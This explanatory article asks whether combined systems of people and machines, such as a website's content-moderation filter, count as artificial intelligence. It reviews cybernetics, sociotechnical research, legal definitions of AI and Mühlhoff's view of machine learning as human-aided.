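# Whether combined systems of people and machines count as artificial intelligence, and who controls whom in them

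## What is a coupled human-machine system?

A coupled human-machine system is a set of people and machines that continually respond to each other's outputs and that an observer studies as one system. An everyday example is the filter that keeps fraud and abuse off a website. A model, meaning a trained program, scores each new post for how likely it is to break the site's rules. Other software deletes posts with very high scores and publishes those with very low scores, while paid reviewers decide on the rest. Every few weeks, engineers retrain the model on the reviewers' decisions, so the software can publish or delete some kinds of posts that used to need a person. The reviewers then get a different mix of posts, and their decisions on those are used in the next round of training.

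The term "artificial intelligence" could apply to the whole arrangement, including the reviewers, or only to the model. Someone who thinks scoring posts takes no intelligence might apply it to neither. Who controls whom is a separate question. Managers write the rules, reviewers shape the model by applying them, and the model's scores determine which posts the reviewers see. Someone could call the whole arrangement an AI and still think the managers control it, or call only the model an AI and worry that it controls the reviewers.

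### Feedback and coupling

The filter depends on feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as input and changes what it does next. For example, if someone sets a household thermostat to 20 degrees and it measures 18, it switches the boiler on. The room warms, which raises the next reading, and once the reading passes 20 the thermostat switches the boiler off. The room then cools and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the returning signal opposes the departure from the target. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the input, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

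The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the algebra for the general case in *Cybernetics* (1948). In his notation, X is the setting, A is the strength of the machinery and λ is the share of the output that is subtracted from the setting. The machinery then receives Y = X − λAY, so its output is AY = AX / (1 + λA). Suppose A is a plain number and λ is 1. If A is 9, the output is 0.9X. If the machinery weakens and A falls to 4, the output falls only to 0.8X, whereas without feedback it would have fallen from 9X to 4X. A controller that checks its results can therefore work with poor knowledge of the machinery it controls.

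Delay can make this feedback unstable. If the machinery simply passes its input along one interval late, each error comes back at the next interval multiplied by −λ. With λ at 0.5, an error of 8 becomes −4, then 2, then −1, and dies away. With λ at 1.5, it becomes −12, then 18, then −27, and keeps growing. Wiener puts the limit for a pure delay at exactly 1, above which the swings grow larger. A content filter retrains on decisions that are weeks old, so it also risks overcorrecting, though it shouldn't be treated as a linear circuit.

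People can be part of such a loop. Wiener describes a railway signalman who works the signals and switches with levers. Because a switch may freeze or snow may bend a signal arm, each device reports its actual position to the tower, and the signalman acts on the report. Wiener calls the signalman a human link in the chain of feedback. Interlocks between the levers rule out some of the more disastrous combinations, so the machinery also limits which commands the signalman can give.

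In driving, the machine also changes what the person perceives. When a driver turns the wheel, the car turns and the view through the windscreen shifts, which guides the driver's next movement. Wiener notes that drivers on an icy road give the wheel a series of small, quick nudges, too weak to cause a skid but strong enough to let them feel whether one is near. They act on the car partly to find out what it will do. "Coupling" means this continuing, two-way dependence. The reviewers at the website are in the same position as the driver, but at a much slower pace. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) argues that researchers have to follow such systems over many rounds because people's behaviour affects how the machine responds, and the responses may alter what people expect and decide.

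Coupling does not determine where a system ends. During the Second World War, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns and found that a human gun-pointer was usually "coupled into" the aiming apparatus as an essential part of it, so designers had to include the gun-pointer's characteristics in their mathematics. The enemy pilot and the gunners also respond to each other, since the pilot starts to zigzag once the first shell bursts and the gunners adjust their aim to the zigzags. Yet hardly anyone would count the pilot as part of the gun crew's system. The same goes for spammers who reword their posts until the filter lets them through. An observer has to draw the boundary, usually by asking whose purpose the system serves, and an observer interested in air combat as a whole could reasonably draw it around both sides.

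### Three traditions and their units of study

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and organisations, grew out of that gunnery work. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces its founding paper to an attempt by Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. They wrote that paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not what it is made of, and called its behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its hands are not heading for any final state. They also distinguished purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what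 the object does.

Their best evidence came from illness. A machine that overcorrects will swing back and forth past its target, and so will the hand of a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water. Wiener recalls that he and Bigelow predicted the symptom first and then asked Rosenblueth whether any such condition existed; Rosenblueth answered at once that it did. The match is striking, but it is only between two patterns of failure, and the paper itself reports deep internal differences between organisms and machines. Wiener's 1948 book named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for steersman. The field studies goal-seeking loops, whatever their parts are made of, which makes it easy to describe reviewers and a model as one system. But even a thermostat has a "purpose" by this definition, so we can infer very little about whether a content filter is intelligent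 from the fact that it pursues a goal in this sense.

The study of sociotechnical systems, which depend on technology, people and social rules together, began in coal mines. Trist and Bamforth (1951), in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, studied what happened when mechanised mining replaced a method in which small, self-organising groups shared the job. Machinery now prepared the coalface and conveyors carried the coal away, but men still filled the conveyors by hand, and different shifts did different stages. A passage from the tradition's early work, reproduced in The Lean Thinker's *What is a "Socio-Technical System?"* (2022), describes the filler as cut off from those "with whom he formerly shared the coal-getting task as a whole". By the same account, which is admittedly oversimplified, fillers arrived to find every obstacle left by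 the two earlier shifts, resented the lack of support and stopped making any extra effort.

This could happen even if nothing was wrong with the conveyor. Trist and Bamforth concluded that safety and output depended on how the machinery and the social organisation fitted together, and that designers must work on both at once. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who continued the research in pits in North West Durham, credit the 1951 study with the idea of treating each production unit as one socio-technical system. Researchers in this tradition also took an early interest in who directs the work. Trist et al. describe mining teams that regulated themselves and split their pay equally, and use the 1951 term "responsible autonomy" for this arrangement. A case study of one industry cannot show that joint design always improves results, but it gives reason to examine the reviewers' quotas, their shifts,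 and whether they ever learn what became of a post they passed along, as well as the filter's accuracy.

Distributed cognition, which came much later, is the view that a group of people and tools can remember, calculate and decide as a whole. Its standard works are the studies of ship navigation and airline cockpits that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins published in 1995. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* applies the questions psychologists ask about one mind, how it represents information and how it transforms and combines those representations, to the pilots and instruments together. A cockpit is easier to study in this way because much of what passes between pilots, dials and printed cards is visible, whereas a psychologist has to infer what goes on in a head. A researcher taking this approach to the website would follow a single post from score to queue to verdict to training record,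 and ask at each step what form the information takes and who or what can read it.

All three traditions study people and machines as one unit, and current research does the same. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) assume that people and machines form a single social system, whose collective results nobody can deduce from the behaviour of either alone. They list content moderation among their examples. Even if such a unit is useful for explaining results, the claim that it thinks, or deserves the name "artificial intelligence", needs its own argument.

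### Why artificial intelligence and cybernetics parted

Artificial intelligence grew partly out of work on feedback, goals and machines that learn. In 1955 John McCarthy, newly arrived at Dartmouth College, proposed a summer research project under the name "artificial intelligence". The participants would try to make machines use language, form concepts and solve problems that only humans could then solve. Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, judges that the 1956 meeting fell short of its ambitions but did distinguish the new field from several related efforts. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (2000) wrote that one reason for the new term was to escape association with cybernetics, because he thought its concentration on analog feedback (feedback through continuously varying signals) was misguided. Another was to avoid having either to accept Wiener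 as a guru or to argue with him.

A technical disagreement underlay the personal one. McCarthy recalls that the Dartmouth meeting was the first to publicly emphasize programming computers as the way forward, and that Wiener and the other cyberneticians had not thought in those terms. The showpiece of the time was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Communications of the ACM's *Conjoined Twins* explains that it treated reasoning as a search through a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to prune unpromising branches. Such a program can run from start to finish without human intervention. In McCarthy's account, people mattered to the project mainly because the way they did tasks offered clues to effective methods.

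So researchers in artificial intelligence asked how to make a machine intelligent, while cyberneticians asked how a system of any kind reaches its goals. In *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics*, Pangaro draws the contrast more sharply, saying that AI researchers treat knowledge as something to store inside a machine, while cyberneticians see intelligence as belonging to an interaction. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for the content filter's intelligence inside the model. But Pangaro is a cybernetician describing the other field, and his description fits the rule-based programs of the 1980s better than anything since. McCarthy's account is also partisan, and he wrote it long after the events. Both accounts agree that researchers in the two fields were asking different questions, and this is probably the most reliable part of either.

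Cybernetics and artificial intelligence were never cleanly separated. Research on neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections change with training, began as part of cybernetics. Newell recalled that it lost out to symbol-processing programs, and that its supporters ended up in electrical engineering departments while the "AI folk" went to computer science. Neural networks later came back under the name "AI", which now refers almost exclusively to them, according to Communications of the ACM. Pangaro doubts that the cybernetic outlook came back with them.

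Cybernetics did not advocate keeping people in the loop. Wiener advised engineers to remove people from any long computation except at the very beginning and the very end, because the slowest step sets the pace for the rest. By that advice, putting human reviewers in the middle of a content filter is a design fault unless they supply something the model cannot.

### The model and the system around it

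The filter's model gives each post a number but doesn't delete anything. Separate software compares that number with cut-offs that a manager chose. The system also includes written rules, a queue, reviewers, perhaps an appeals desk, a store of old decisions and a timetable for retraining. If the manager lowers the cut-off for deletion, more posts disappear even though the model hasn't changed. A complaint that the filter "can't recognise satire" might therefore be about the model's scores, the cut-off, or a rule requiring reviewers to delete satire along with other posts.

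*The new cybernetics*, from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, describes the school's subject as "the system beyond the metal", meaning the technical, human and environmental setting of machines that sense and act.

An experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe shows how much the setting can matter. Ishowo-Oloko and others (2019) had people play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some played against a person and some against a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at drawing out cooperation, but that advantage vanished when players knew they were facing a bot. Testing the bots without varying what players believed would have given a misleading measure of their effect.

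In ordinary speech, "the AI" can mean either the model or the whole arrangement of people and software. A user who says "the AI deleted my post" may be talking about a post that a reviewer deleted by hand, or one that software deleted because its score passed a cut-off set by a manager. The sentence is true in both cases if "the AI" means the whole arrangement. If it means only the model, the sentence is false in the first case and at best loose in the second.

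## Do definitions of artificial intelligence allow for people inside the system?

A definition of artificial intelligence could settle whether "the AI" that deleted a post includes the reviewers, but hardly anyone has written one for that purpose. Researchers wanted to know whether a machine could be intelligent, and lawmakers wanted to know which products to regulate. Both tended to mention the people in the system only briefly, if at all. Their definitions still imply different answers through what they say about machines, inputs and outputs.

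### Behaviour, agents and scores

The best-known test of machine intelligence looks only at behaviour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) refused to define "machine" and "think" by common usage, because then whether machines can think would be a question for an opinion poll. He replaced the question with a game in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine does well if the questioner can't tell them apart.

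Turing's imitation game needs a rule about who may play, because a person secretly typing the machine's answers would ruin it. Turing wanted to permit every engineering technique, even one that produced a machine its builders couldn't explain, but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He found it hard to write a definition that met these conditions, so he allowed only digital computers. People may therefore build the machine and teach it whatever they like, but they may not answer for it during the game.

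The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, starts from the agent, which is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators (the parts that change something, such as a motor). *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) points out that Russell and Norvig distinguish the agent function from the agent program. The agent function is an abstract rule that maps everything the agent has perceived so far to an action, and the agent program is the concrete software that carries out the rule on a physical device. Because the function is only a rule, a person or a firm could follow it without the computer that an agent program needs.

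Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that pay out rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more. An agent that earns 0.8 in a 2-bit environment and 0.4 in a 5-bit one gets 0.8/4 + 0.4/32 = 0.2125 from the two together. Nobody can calculate the full score, because no procedure finds K for every environment, but in principle anything that turns observations into actions has one. A firm of clerks would have a score, and so would each clerk. The formula measures intelligence of any origin and leaves "artificial" undefined.

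### "Machine-based" systems in policy and law

Most policymakers now use a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. In 2018, an OECD expert group wrote a description that explicitly allows people to be part of an AI system. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, an AI system has sensors that collect data, an "operational logic" that interprets the data and produces an output, and actuators that act on that output to change the environment. The sensors and actuators "can be either machines or people", though the system's key power lies in the logic.

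One of the OECD's examples is credit scoring. Sun and colleagues note that, on a strict reading of the OECD's description, a program that produces credit scores isn't a complete AI system, because it has no actuator until somebody at the bank grants or refuses the loan. Counting that person as the actuator makes the system a hybrid of software and clerk, which may not be what most people mean by AI. Oddly, a clerk who carries out whatever the score implies would then be part of the AI system, while one who weighs the score against other evidence would be taking over some of the operational logic, where the description doesn't explicitly include people.

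The OECD later removed references to people from its definition of artificial intelligence. In 2019 the definition included "human-based inputs" and allowed for models that people construct by hand. The OECD's council revised its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 8 November 2023, partly to take account of generative AI. The newer definition covers a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and does not mention people. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition.

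Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same way, as a "machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", that may adapt after deployment, and that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break this definition into seven elements and explain what "machine-based" means. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

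The Commission uses "machine" to mean hardware and software, but also includes "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity". Read very literally, that might cover a room of clerks doing sums, though the drafters presumably had something like laboratory-grown tissue in mind. The autonomy requirement rules the clerks out more firmly, because an AI system must have some independence from human involvement and a system that works only by full manual operation has none.

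Short of that extreme, people can be heavily involved and still be outside the system. A person may type in every input, provided that nobody dictates the output. People may label thousands of emails as spam or not spam, and the European Commission treats those labels as data from which the system learns. Software may recommend a job candidate to a manager, who then chooses; if other software applied the recommendation automatically, the Commission would call it a decision. The content filter's highest and lowest scores therefore lead to decisions, while those in the middle lead to something more like recommendations. The reviewers are outside the AI system in both cases.

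Whether something counts as an "AI system" under the Act depends on whether it infers, not on whether it is intelligent. The Commission excludes software that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and chess programs that search ahead and judge positions by fixed rules. Yet it lists deductive engines and search methods among AI techniques. The Logic Theorist, which searched by rules of thumb, could therefore be included or excluded.

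### Where a model ends and a system begins

Sun and colleagues studied how people define "AI model" and "AI system". They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of either term or a synonym. They found 896 papers, but only 37 passed screening. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, including Chinese ones translated by a native speaker. They found definitions of "AI system" and related terms 83 times, and definitions of "AI model" 43 times.

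Most of the official definitions are related. A 2019 OECD report drew on the concept of an agent in the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. From there the concept passed into an international technical standard, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the AI Act. The OECD later revised its text with the European one in mind, and the final European text moved towards that revision. Because these bodies largely took the wording from each other, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

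The meaning of "model" also changed. In the 2019 report, the word meant a representation of the environment that an AI system could use. By 2024, the OECD used it for a representation, for a core component of the system, and for any function from inputs to outputs. This matters in Europe because the AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture needed to use them. A system is one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration connecting these with "any additional components". A system prompt, which is a standing instruction that a company adds to every conversation, is outside the model, and so is a database that the software looks things up in. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters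 trained to adjust a model, is part of the model. Filters on inputs and outputs may also be part of it, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

"Any additional components" could include a person, but the broader definition it rests on again requires a machine-based system, and Sun et al. treat inputs as coming from outside that system. In the content filter, they would draw the line between the scoring model and the software that applies the cut-offs, and the reviewers would fall outside both. They concede that the boundaries could seem arbitrary, and they leave open whether the tools available to an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) belong to the system. If an agent can send questions to a colleague, the same problem arises over whether that person belongs to the system.

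### People as building blocks

Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, begin with systems that already contain people. Philosophers of technology had described sociotechnical systems as combinations of technologies, human agents and institutions (social rules, from laws to habits). For AI systems, van de Poel proposes adding artificial agents, which adapt to their environment by themselves but have no intentions, and technical rules, which regulate those agents much as institutions regulate people.

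In the content filter, the servers and screens are technologies, the reviewers and managers are human agents, and the written policy on satire is an institution. The coded cut-offs look like technical rules. It is less clear whether the filter contains an artificial agent. Kudina and van de Poel observe that older sociotechnical systems also learn, but only through the people in them. The filter's model likewise changes only when engineers retrain it, so on a strict reading the filter would be an ordinary sociotechnical system with clever software. A filter that updated itself after every verdict would more easily count as having an artificial agent.

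Kudina and van de Poel write both that AI is embedded in sociotechnical systems and that AI systems are sociotechnical systems, which are different claims. If the AI is embedded in the website's moderation department, the company could sack all the reviewers and still have the same AI in a worse setting, but if the AI system is the whole department, sacking them removes part of the AI. The first claim is about what the AI causally depends on, and the second is about what it is made of. Rainer Mühlhoff's claim that AI is located in networks of people and machines is also of the second kind. So is the stronger wording in an EU–US document on AI terminology that Kudina and van de Poel quote, which describes AI as "constituted by" social and political factors as well as technological ones. But most of Kudina and van de Poel's own examples, in which results depend on officials, rules and culture,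 would be just as true if the AI were only embedded.

A definition can also be sociotechnical without counting people as parts of the system. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, divides existing definitions into "rationalistic" ones, about systems that reason and act towards a goal, and "humanistic" ones, which compare machines with people. Rationalistic definitions alone can cover too much. A loose one would include linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, because a regression program takes in information, optimises something and improves with more data, even though it can't pick its own variables or form a new concept. Humanistic definitions depend on what people expect of machines, and those expectations change.

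Dahlke combines the two, proposing that AI means "digital machine-based systems" that process inputs, infer concepts and generate outputs. The definition also requires that people can expect these systems to act with some degree of autonomy, and that their purpose is to automate human labour or augment human intelligence. It therefore refers to people's expectations and to the work the system does for them, but the system itself is entirely digital.

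### Four cases

The definitions disagree most clearly on cases unlike those they were written for. One is a mail-order company of 1900 that runs on clerks, ledgers and written rules. Another is a website that sends each image to five paid labellers and publishes the majority answer, with no trained model. A third is a search engine that learns from users' clicks how to order its results. The last is an office where AI agents draft contracts and chase invoices, staff handle whatever is difficult, and each side passes work to the other.

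| Definition | Company without computers | Crowd of labellers | Search engine | Office of people and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Could converse, but people may not play | Could converse, but people may not play | May play, but a list of links would not pass | AI agents may play if staff don't answer for them |
| Agent that perceives and acts | An agent without an agent program | An agent, but people do the judging | Yes | The office is an agent, but only its AI agents run agent programs |
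| Performance across environments | Has a score | Has a score | Has a score | Has a score |
| Sensors, logic and actuators (OECD, 2018) | No | No | Yes, perhaps with users as sensors | Yes, with staff who collect data or carry out outputs |
| Machine-based system (EU) | No | No | Yes, without its users | Only the AI agents and their software |
| Five building blocks | Sociotechnical, but not AI | Sociotechnical, but not AI | Yes, with the people who run and use it | Yes, with its staff |
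| Digital system with a human purpose | No | No | Yes, without its users | Only the AI agents and their software |

Whether a company counts as artificial intelligence depends on whether the definition requires a machine. A company is artificial in the sense that people created it, through contracts and a charter, and its clerks supply the intelligence. The philosopher Christian List has compared companies with AI systems on the ground that both can be artificial agents. But Sun et al. take the "artificial" in AI to mean non-human, and on that reading a company is neither artificial nor a machine.

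Whether the labellers' system counts as artificial intelligence depends on what "artificial" describes. The arrangement is artificial and its answers may be very good, but the intelligence behind them is human. The system might barely qualify as "machine-based" because computers run the website, but the European Commission's guidelines would still exclude it because the software only follows fixed rules that people wrote. If an engineer then trains a model on the crowd's labels, only the model qualifies.

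The search engine is clearly a machine made by people, so the argument is about "intelligence". The Commission lists search engines among the systems that can use reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and using it would normally be enough to qualify as AI under the Act. A search engine that only ranked pages by last week's average number of clicks would probably fall under the exception for simple prediction. Changing the formula could therefore move the same website in or out of the definition, even if its users behaved exactly as before.

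Whether the office counts depends on how much of a system must be machine for the whole to be "machine-based", and none of these definitions gives a proportion. Noriega et al. treat what they call online institutions, which have both human and artificial participants, as a kind of artificial intelligent system. Rules regulate every interaction between the participants. An office might fit this description if all its work passed through software that applied such rules, but it would fit less well if the staff also settled matters in conversation outside the software.

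### Would a wider definition still pick anything out?

A definition of artificial intelligence that covers every organisation that takes in information and acts on it would include a bakery, so calling the content filter an AI would be uninformative. Sun and colleagues draw on an international terminology standard, which requires a definition to give the features that distinguish a thing from similar things. They add that a legal definition should cover only what the law is meant to govern. Defining AI as any agent that perceives and acts fails this test, and so does Legg and Hutter's score if used to define AI.

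Van de Poel's building blocks do better because they exclude systems without an artificial agent, but one adaptive program may be enough for a system to qualify. If a hospital installed a self-adjusting tool to schedule its cleaners, the whole hospital, including its surgeons, could count as an AI system. A defender might sensibly count only the people whose work depends on the tool, but someone would then have to decide how much dependence is enough.

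The argument for a wide definition, one that includes people, is that a narrow definition leads people to look for faults in the wrong place. Kudina and van de Poel give the example of a government agency that uses an algorithm to find possible welfare fraud. Engineers can check the algorithm against a measure of fairness, but there are several such measures and they conflict, so choosing one requires knowing which mistakes would do the most harm, and to whom. Even with a well-chosen measure, how fairly citizens are treated depends heavily on whether officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal. An auditor who tested only the model could pass it as fair while the agency went on treating people unfairly. In a real case, which became the childcare benefits scandal, a Dutch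 tax agency used an AI system that wrongly put many citizens into high-risk categories.

Safety and responsibility are also hard to assess from the software alone. Kudina and van de Poel summarise how researchers look for gaps in responsibility in automated driving. The researchers check whether the driving system responds to its operators' intentions, and who was involved enough in its decisions to answer for them.

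A criminal case in Shanghai raised a similar issue. According to Sun and colleagues, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit in September 2025. The developers argued that the ability to produce explicit content came with the language model, which a third party had made. The court considered what they had done around the model, including changing the system prompts and weakening the safety constraints. Defining the AI as the model alone would have directed attention to the wrong company. Still, the court could hold the developers responsible without counting them as parts of the AI, and if anything, they were responsible because they had shaped it from outside.

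Fairness and responsibility depend on the people around a model, but this doesn't prove the wide reading, which counts those people as part of the AI. Road safety likewise depends on speed limits and traffic police, but neither is part of a car. Sun et al. recommend that when a technical term is too narrow for a law's purpose, lawmakers should openly extend the law's scope rather than redefine the term. The AI Act does something like this by leaving staff out of the definition and imposing separate duties of human oversight. An auditor can also examine the whole welfare agency as a sociotechnical system without deciding whether the agency is an AI.

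The comparison with road safety holds only where the people and the software do different jobs. Traffic police don't drive the car, but the reviewers make some of the content filter's judgments, and the model learns from those judgments.

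## Is machine learning already a human-machine system?

The content filter's model learned from reviewers' verdicts, so it depends on them even when it scores a post that no reviewer will see. Most commercial machine learning depends on people in a similar way. Mühlhoff (2019), in *Human-aided artificial intelligence*, concludes from this that the AI is the whole network of people and machines, with the trained model only one part of it.

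Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. By 2019 a small company could rent computing power and download the algorithms, but it still needed examples, which people usually had to produce. Companies therefore designed websites and apps that people would use for their own reasons, producing data that could train a model. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff argues that whatever gets people to supply this data is as much a part of the AI's machinery as the algorithm is. In his view, deep learning captures human abilities instead of simulating them.

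### Five ways to capture human abilities

Mühlhoff's earliest example comes from human computation, the use of people as steps in a computer's procedure. The computer scientist Luis von Ahn, who developed the idea, said in a 2006 lecture that people had spent 9 billion hours playing Solitaire in 2003. He thought they could spend some of that time on problems computers couldn't yet solve, such as recognising objects in pictures.

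Von Ahn and Laura Dabbish had already built the ESP game for this purpose. It paired two strangers who couldn't communicate and showed them the same picture. Each typed words to describe it, and they scored points when both typed the same word. The picture was all they had in common, so a matching word was usually a good label for it. In four months, players produced over 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated that the game could label the roughly 425 million pictures in Google's image search within six months. That would have required a far more popular game, with players labeling nearly a thousand times as many pictures a month as they did at first. Google later acquired the game.

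People played the ESP game because it was fun, but other systems give them less choice. reCAPTCHA, also von Ahn's work, makes people recognise text or images before a website lets them continue, and its operators reuse the answers as training data. Google records which search results people click and whether they come back to try another, and uses this to improve the ranking without setting them a task at all. Mühlhoff calls this "trapping and tracking", and thinks it works because most people don't notice the tracking and feel they can't do without the service.

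Facebook relied on social motives. People named their friends in photographs because this was normal on the site, and the names could train a program to recognise faces. In 2017, when the program was already fairly accurate, Facebook began notifying people when it recognised them in someone's photo, and let them say if it was wrong. The company presented this as a privacy feature, but Mühlhoff points out that it also steadily supplied corrections. Insurers pay for data more openly, with discounts for customers who wear a step counter or put a tracker in the car.

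The last of Mühlhoff's five methods is to pay people directly. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for tasks that take a person a few seconds and pay a few cents. A program can send out a task with a line of code and use the answer in its next step. Mühlhoff includes a short program that has workers produce a sorted list of 50 tourist attractions in Berlin. Many of the workers live in poorer countries and have no secure income, and he describes the platform as a machine that turns "economic power differentials into computing power".

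These examples don't support his conclusion equally well. Someone who names an object or a friend is doing the task that the model should learn, and someone who clicks on a search result is at least judging what looks relevant. But a driver with a tracker in the car isn't judging anybody's risk. Mühlhoff concedes that this contribution may seem indirect, but replies that each driver's record allows one more comparison with other drivers and so does a little of the computing. By that reasoning, anything that supplies data for a prediction helps to compute it, including a volcano whose eruption is being forecast.

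Mühlhoff uses these cases to distinguish two ideas of AI, which he calls simulative and cybernetic. In simulative AI, a machine is intelligent if it behaves like a person, as in Turing's imitation game, and the intelligence is inside the machine. His examples include chess programs and ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966. In cybernetic AI, the intelligence belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and people are working parts of it. The name refers to feedback, since people's behaviour corrects the model and the model's outputs influence people. The distinction is about how machines relate to people, not which algorithms they use, and one system can fit both ideas. For example, a chatbot that learned from millions of people's writing may also do well in the imitation game.

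### Large models as cultural technologies

Large language models learn from far more people than the ESP game reached. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that such models are mainly a new way for people to use what other people know. It compares them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies.

A language model can be compared to a market price. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and want. A builder who sees that copper has become expensive can use less of it without knowing about a strike at a mine. The summary is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out most of the detail, so nobody can work back from the price to the strike. A language model similarly summarises an enormous body of writing by estimating which words are likely to follow which. People can then do things with the summary that they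 couldn't do with the writing itself, such as turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

One of the four, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, says that a technology is cultural if it changes how ideas pass from one mind to another. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval" more than as minds. Farrell and Shalizi repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) and reject the idea that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own.

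Mühlhoff and Farrell et al. agree that models depend on people but apply the word "intelligence" differently. Mühlhoff applies it to the network of people and machines. Farrell et al. reserve intelligent agency for people, at least for now, and treat the model as something people use, like a library catalogue.

Their comparisons also imply different answers about what belongs to the system. A book is still readable after its author dies, and nobody counts the author as part of the book. A market, however, consists largely of its buyers and sellers, and would produce no new prices without them. A trained language model is more like the book, because it is a file of numbers that can still produce cover letters after every applicant whose letter it learned from has retired.

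The claim that large models aren't agents is now less convincing than the comparison with print. In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that these models "simply sample and generate text and images". Companies now build them into agents that write a program, test it and revise it when the test fails. Such an agent may get nearly all its knowledge from other people's writing, but a good lawyer does too, so this dependence doesn't rule out agency.

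### What stops working without the people?

Mühlhoff's evidence shows that deep learning depends on people, but not that those people are parts of the AI. One way to check is to imagine removing them and ask what would happen to the system. If it would fail at once, they are probably doing some of its current work. If it would get worse over weeks or months, they are keeping it up to date. If nothing would change, they only helped to produce it.

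This removal test can mislead. The content filter would stop without electricity, but hardly anyone would call the power station part of an AI. And a website that takes the majority answer of five labellers can lose one and still get an answer, even though all five were doing the labelling. So it also matters what the people do, and the case for counting them as parts is strongest when they supply some of the judgments that lead people to call the system intelligent.

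Most of the human work behind a language model fails the test, because the trained model works just as well after the writers whose text went into it and the raters who compared its draft answers have left. Likewise, once the ESP game's labels are in a database, the players can leave, and a program trained on the labels will recognise as many objects as before.

Mühlhoff's best reply is that in practice training often never ends. A search engine has to deal with new pages and new events, so Google goes on learning from clicks while people use it. Without the clicks, tomorrow's results would be almost the same as today's, but in a year they might be poor. Clicks may help maintain the search engine, but they also carry people's judgments of relevance, which are exactly what the search engine is meant to predict. This makes users different from a mechanic, who services a car but does none of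 the driving and isn't part of the car. It's reasonable to count users as part of what does the searching if being good at search includes keeping up with what people want now, but if it means answering today's query, the model and its software are enough.

### Learning without human answers

Mühlhoff also infers from a 2017 lecture by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that the potential of deep learning is "inherently tied to the cognitive skills of human beings". Ng said that a model's accuracy rises steeply with more training data but usually flattens out at about human level. He also offered a rule of thumb that AI could now or soon automate anything a typical person can do with at most one second of thought.

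The flattening makes sense for supervised learning, in which a model adjusts its parameters until its outputs match known answers. If people supply the answers and get 10% of them wrong in some consistent way, a model that copies them perfectly will be wrong in the same 10% of cases. Even here, human level isn't a strict limit. Suppose that five people label each picture, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

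0.9⁵ + 5 · 0.9⁴ · 0.1 + 10 · 0.9³ · 0.1² ≈ 0.991

A model that learned the majority's answers well could therefore be more accurate than any of the five labellers. Real labellers often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

Models can also learn from results that software checks automatically. In 2017, two years before Mühlhoff's article, DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero without any human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, with the rules of Go determining the winner. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Mühlhoff could fairly answer that he was writing about commercial products, and that Ng had credited supervised learning with almost all of AI's economic value at the time.

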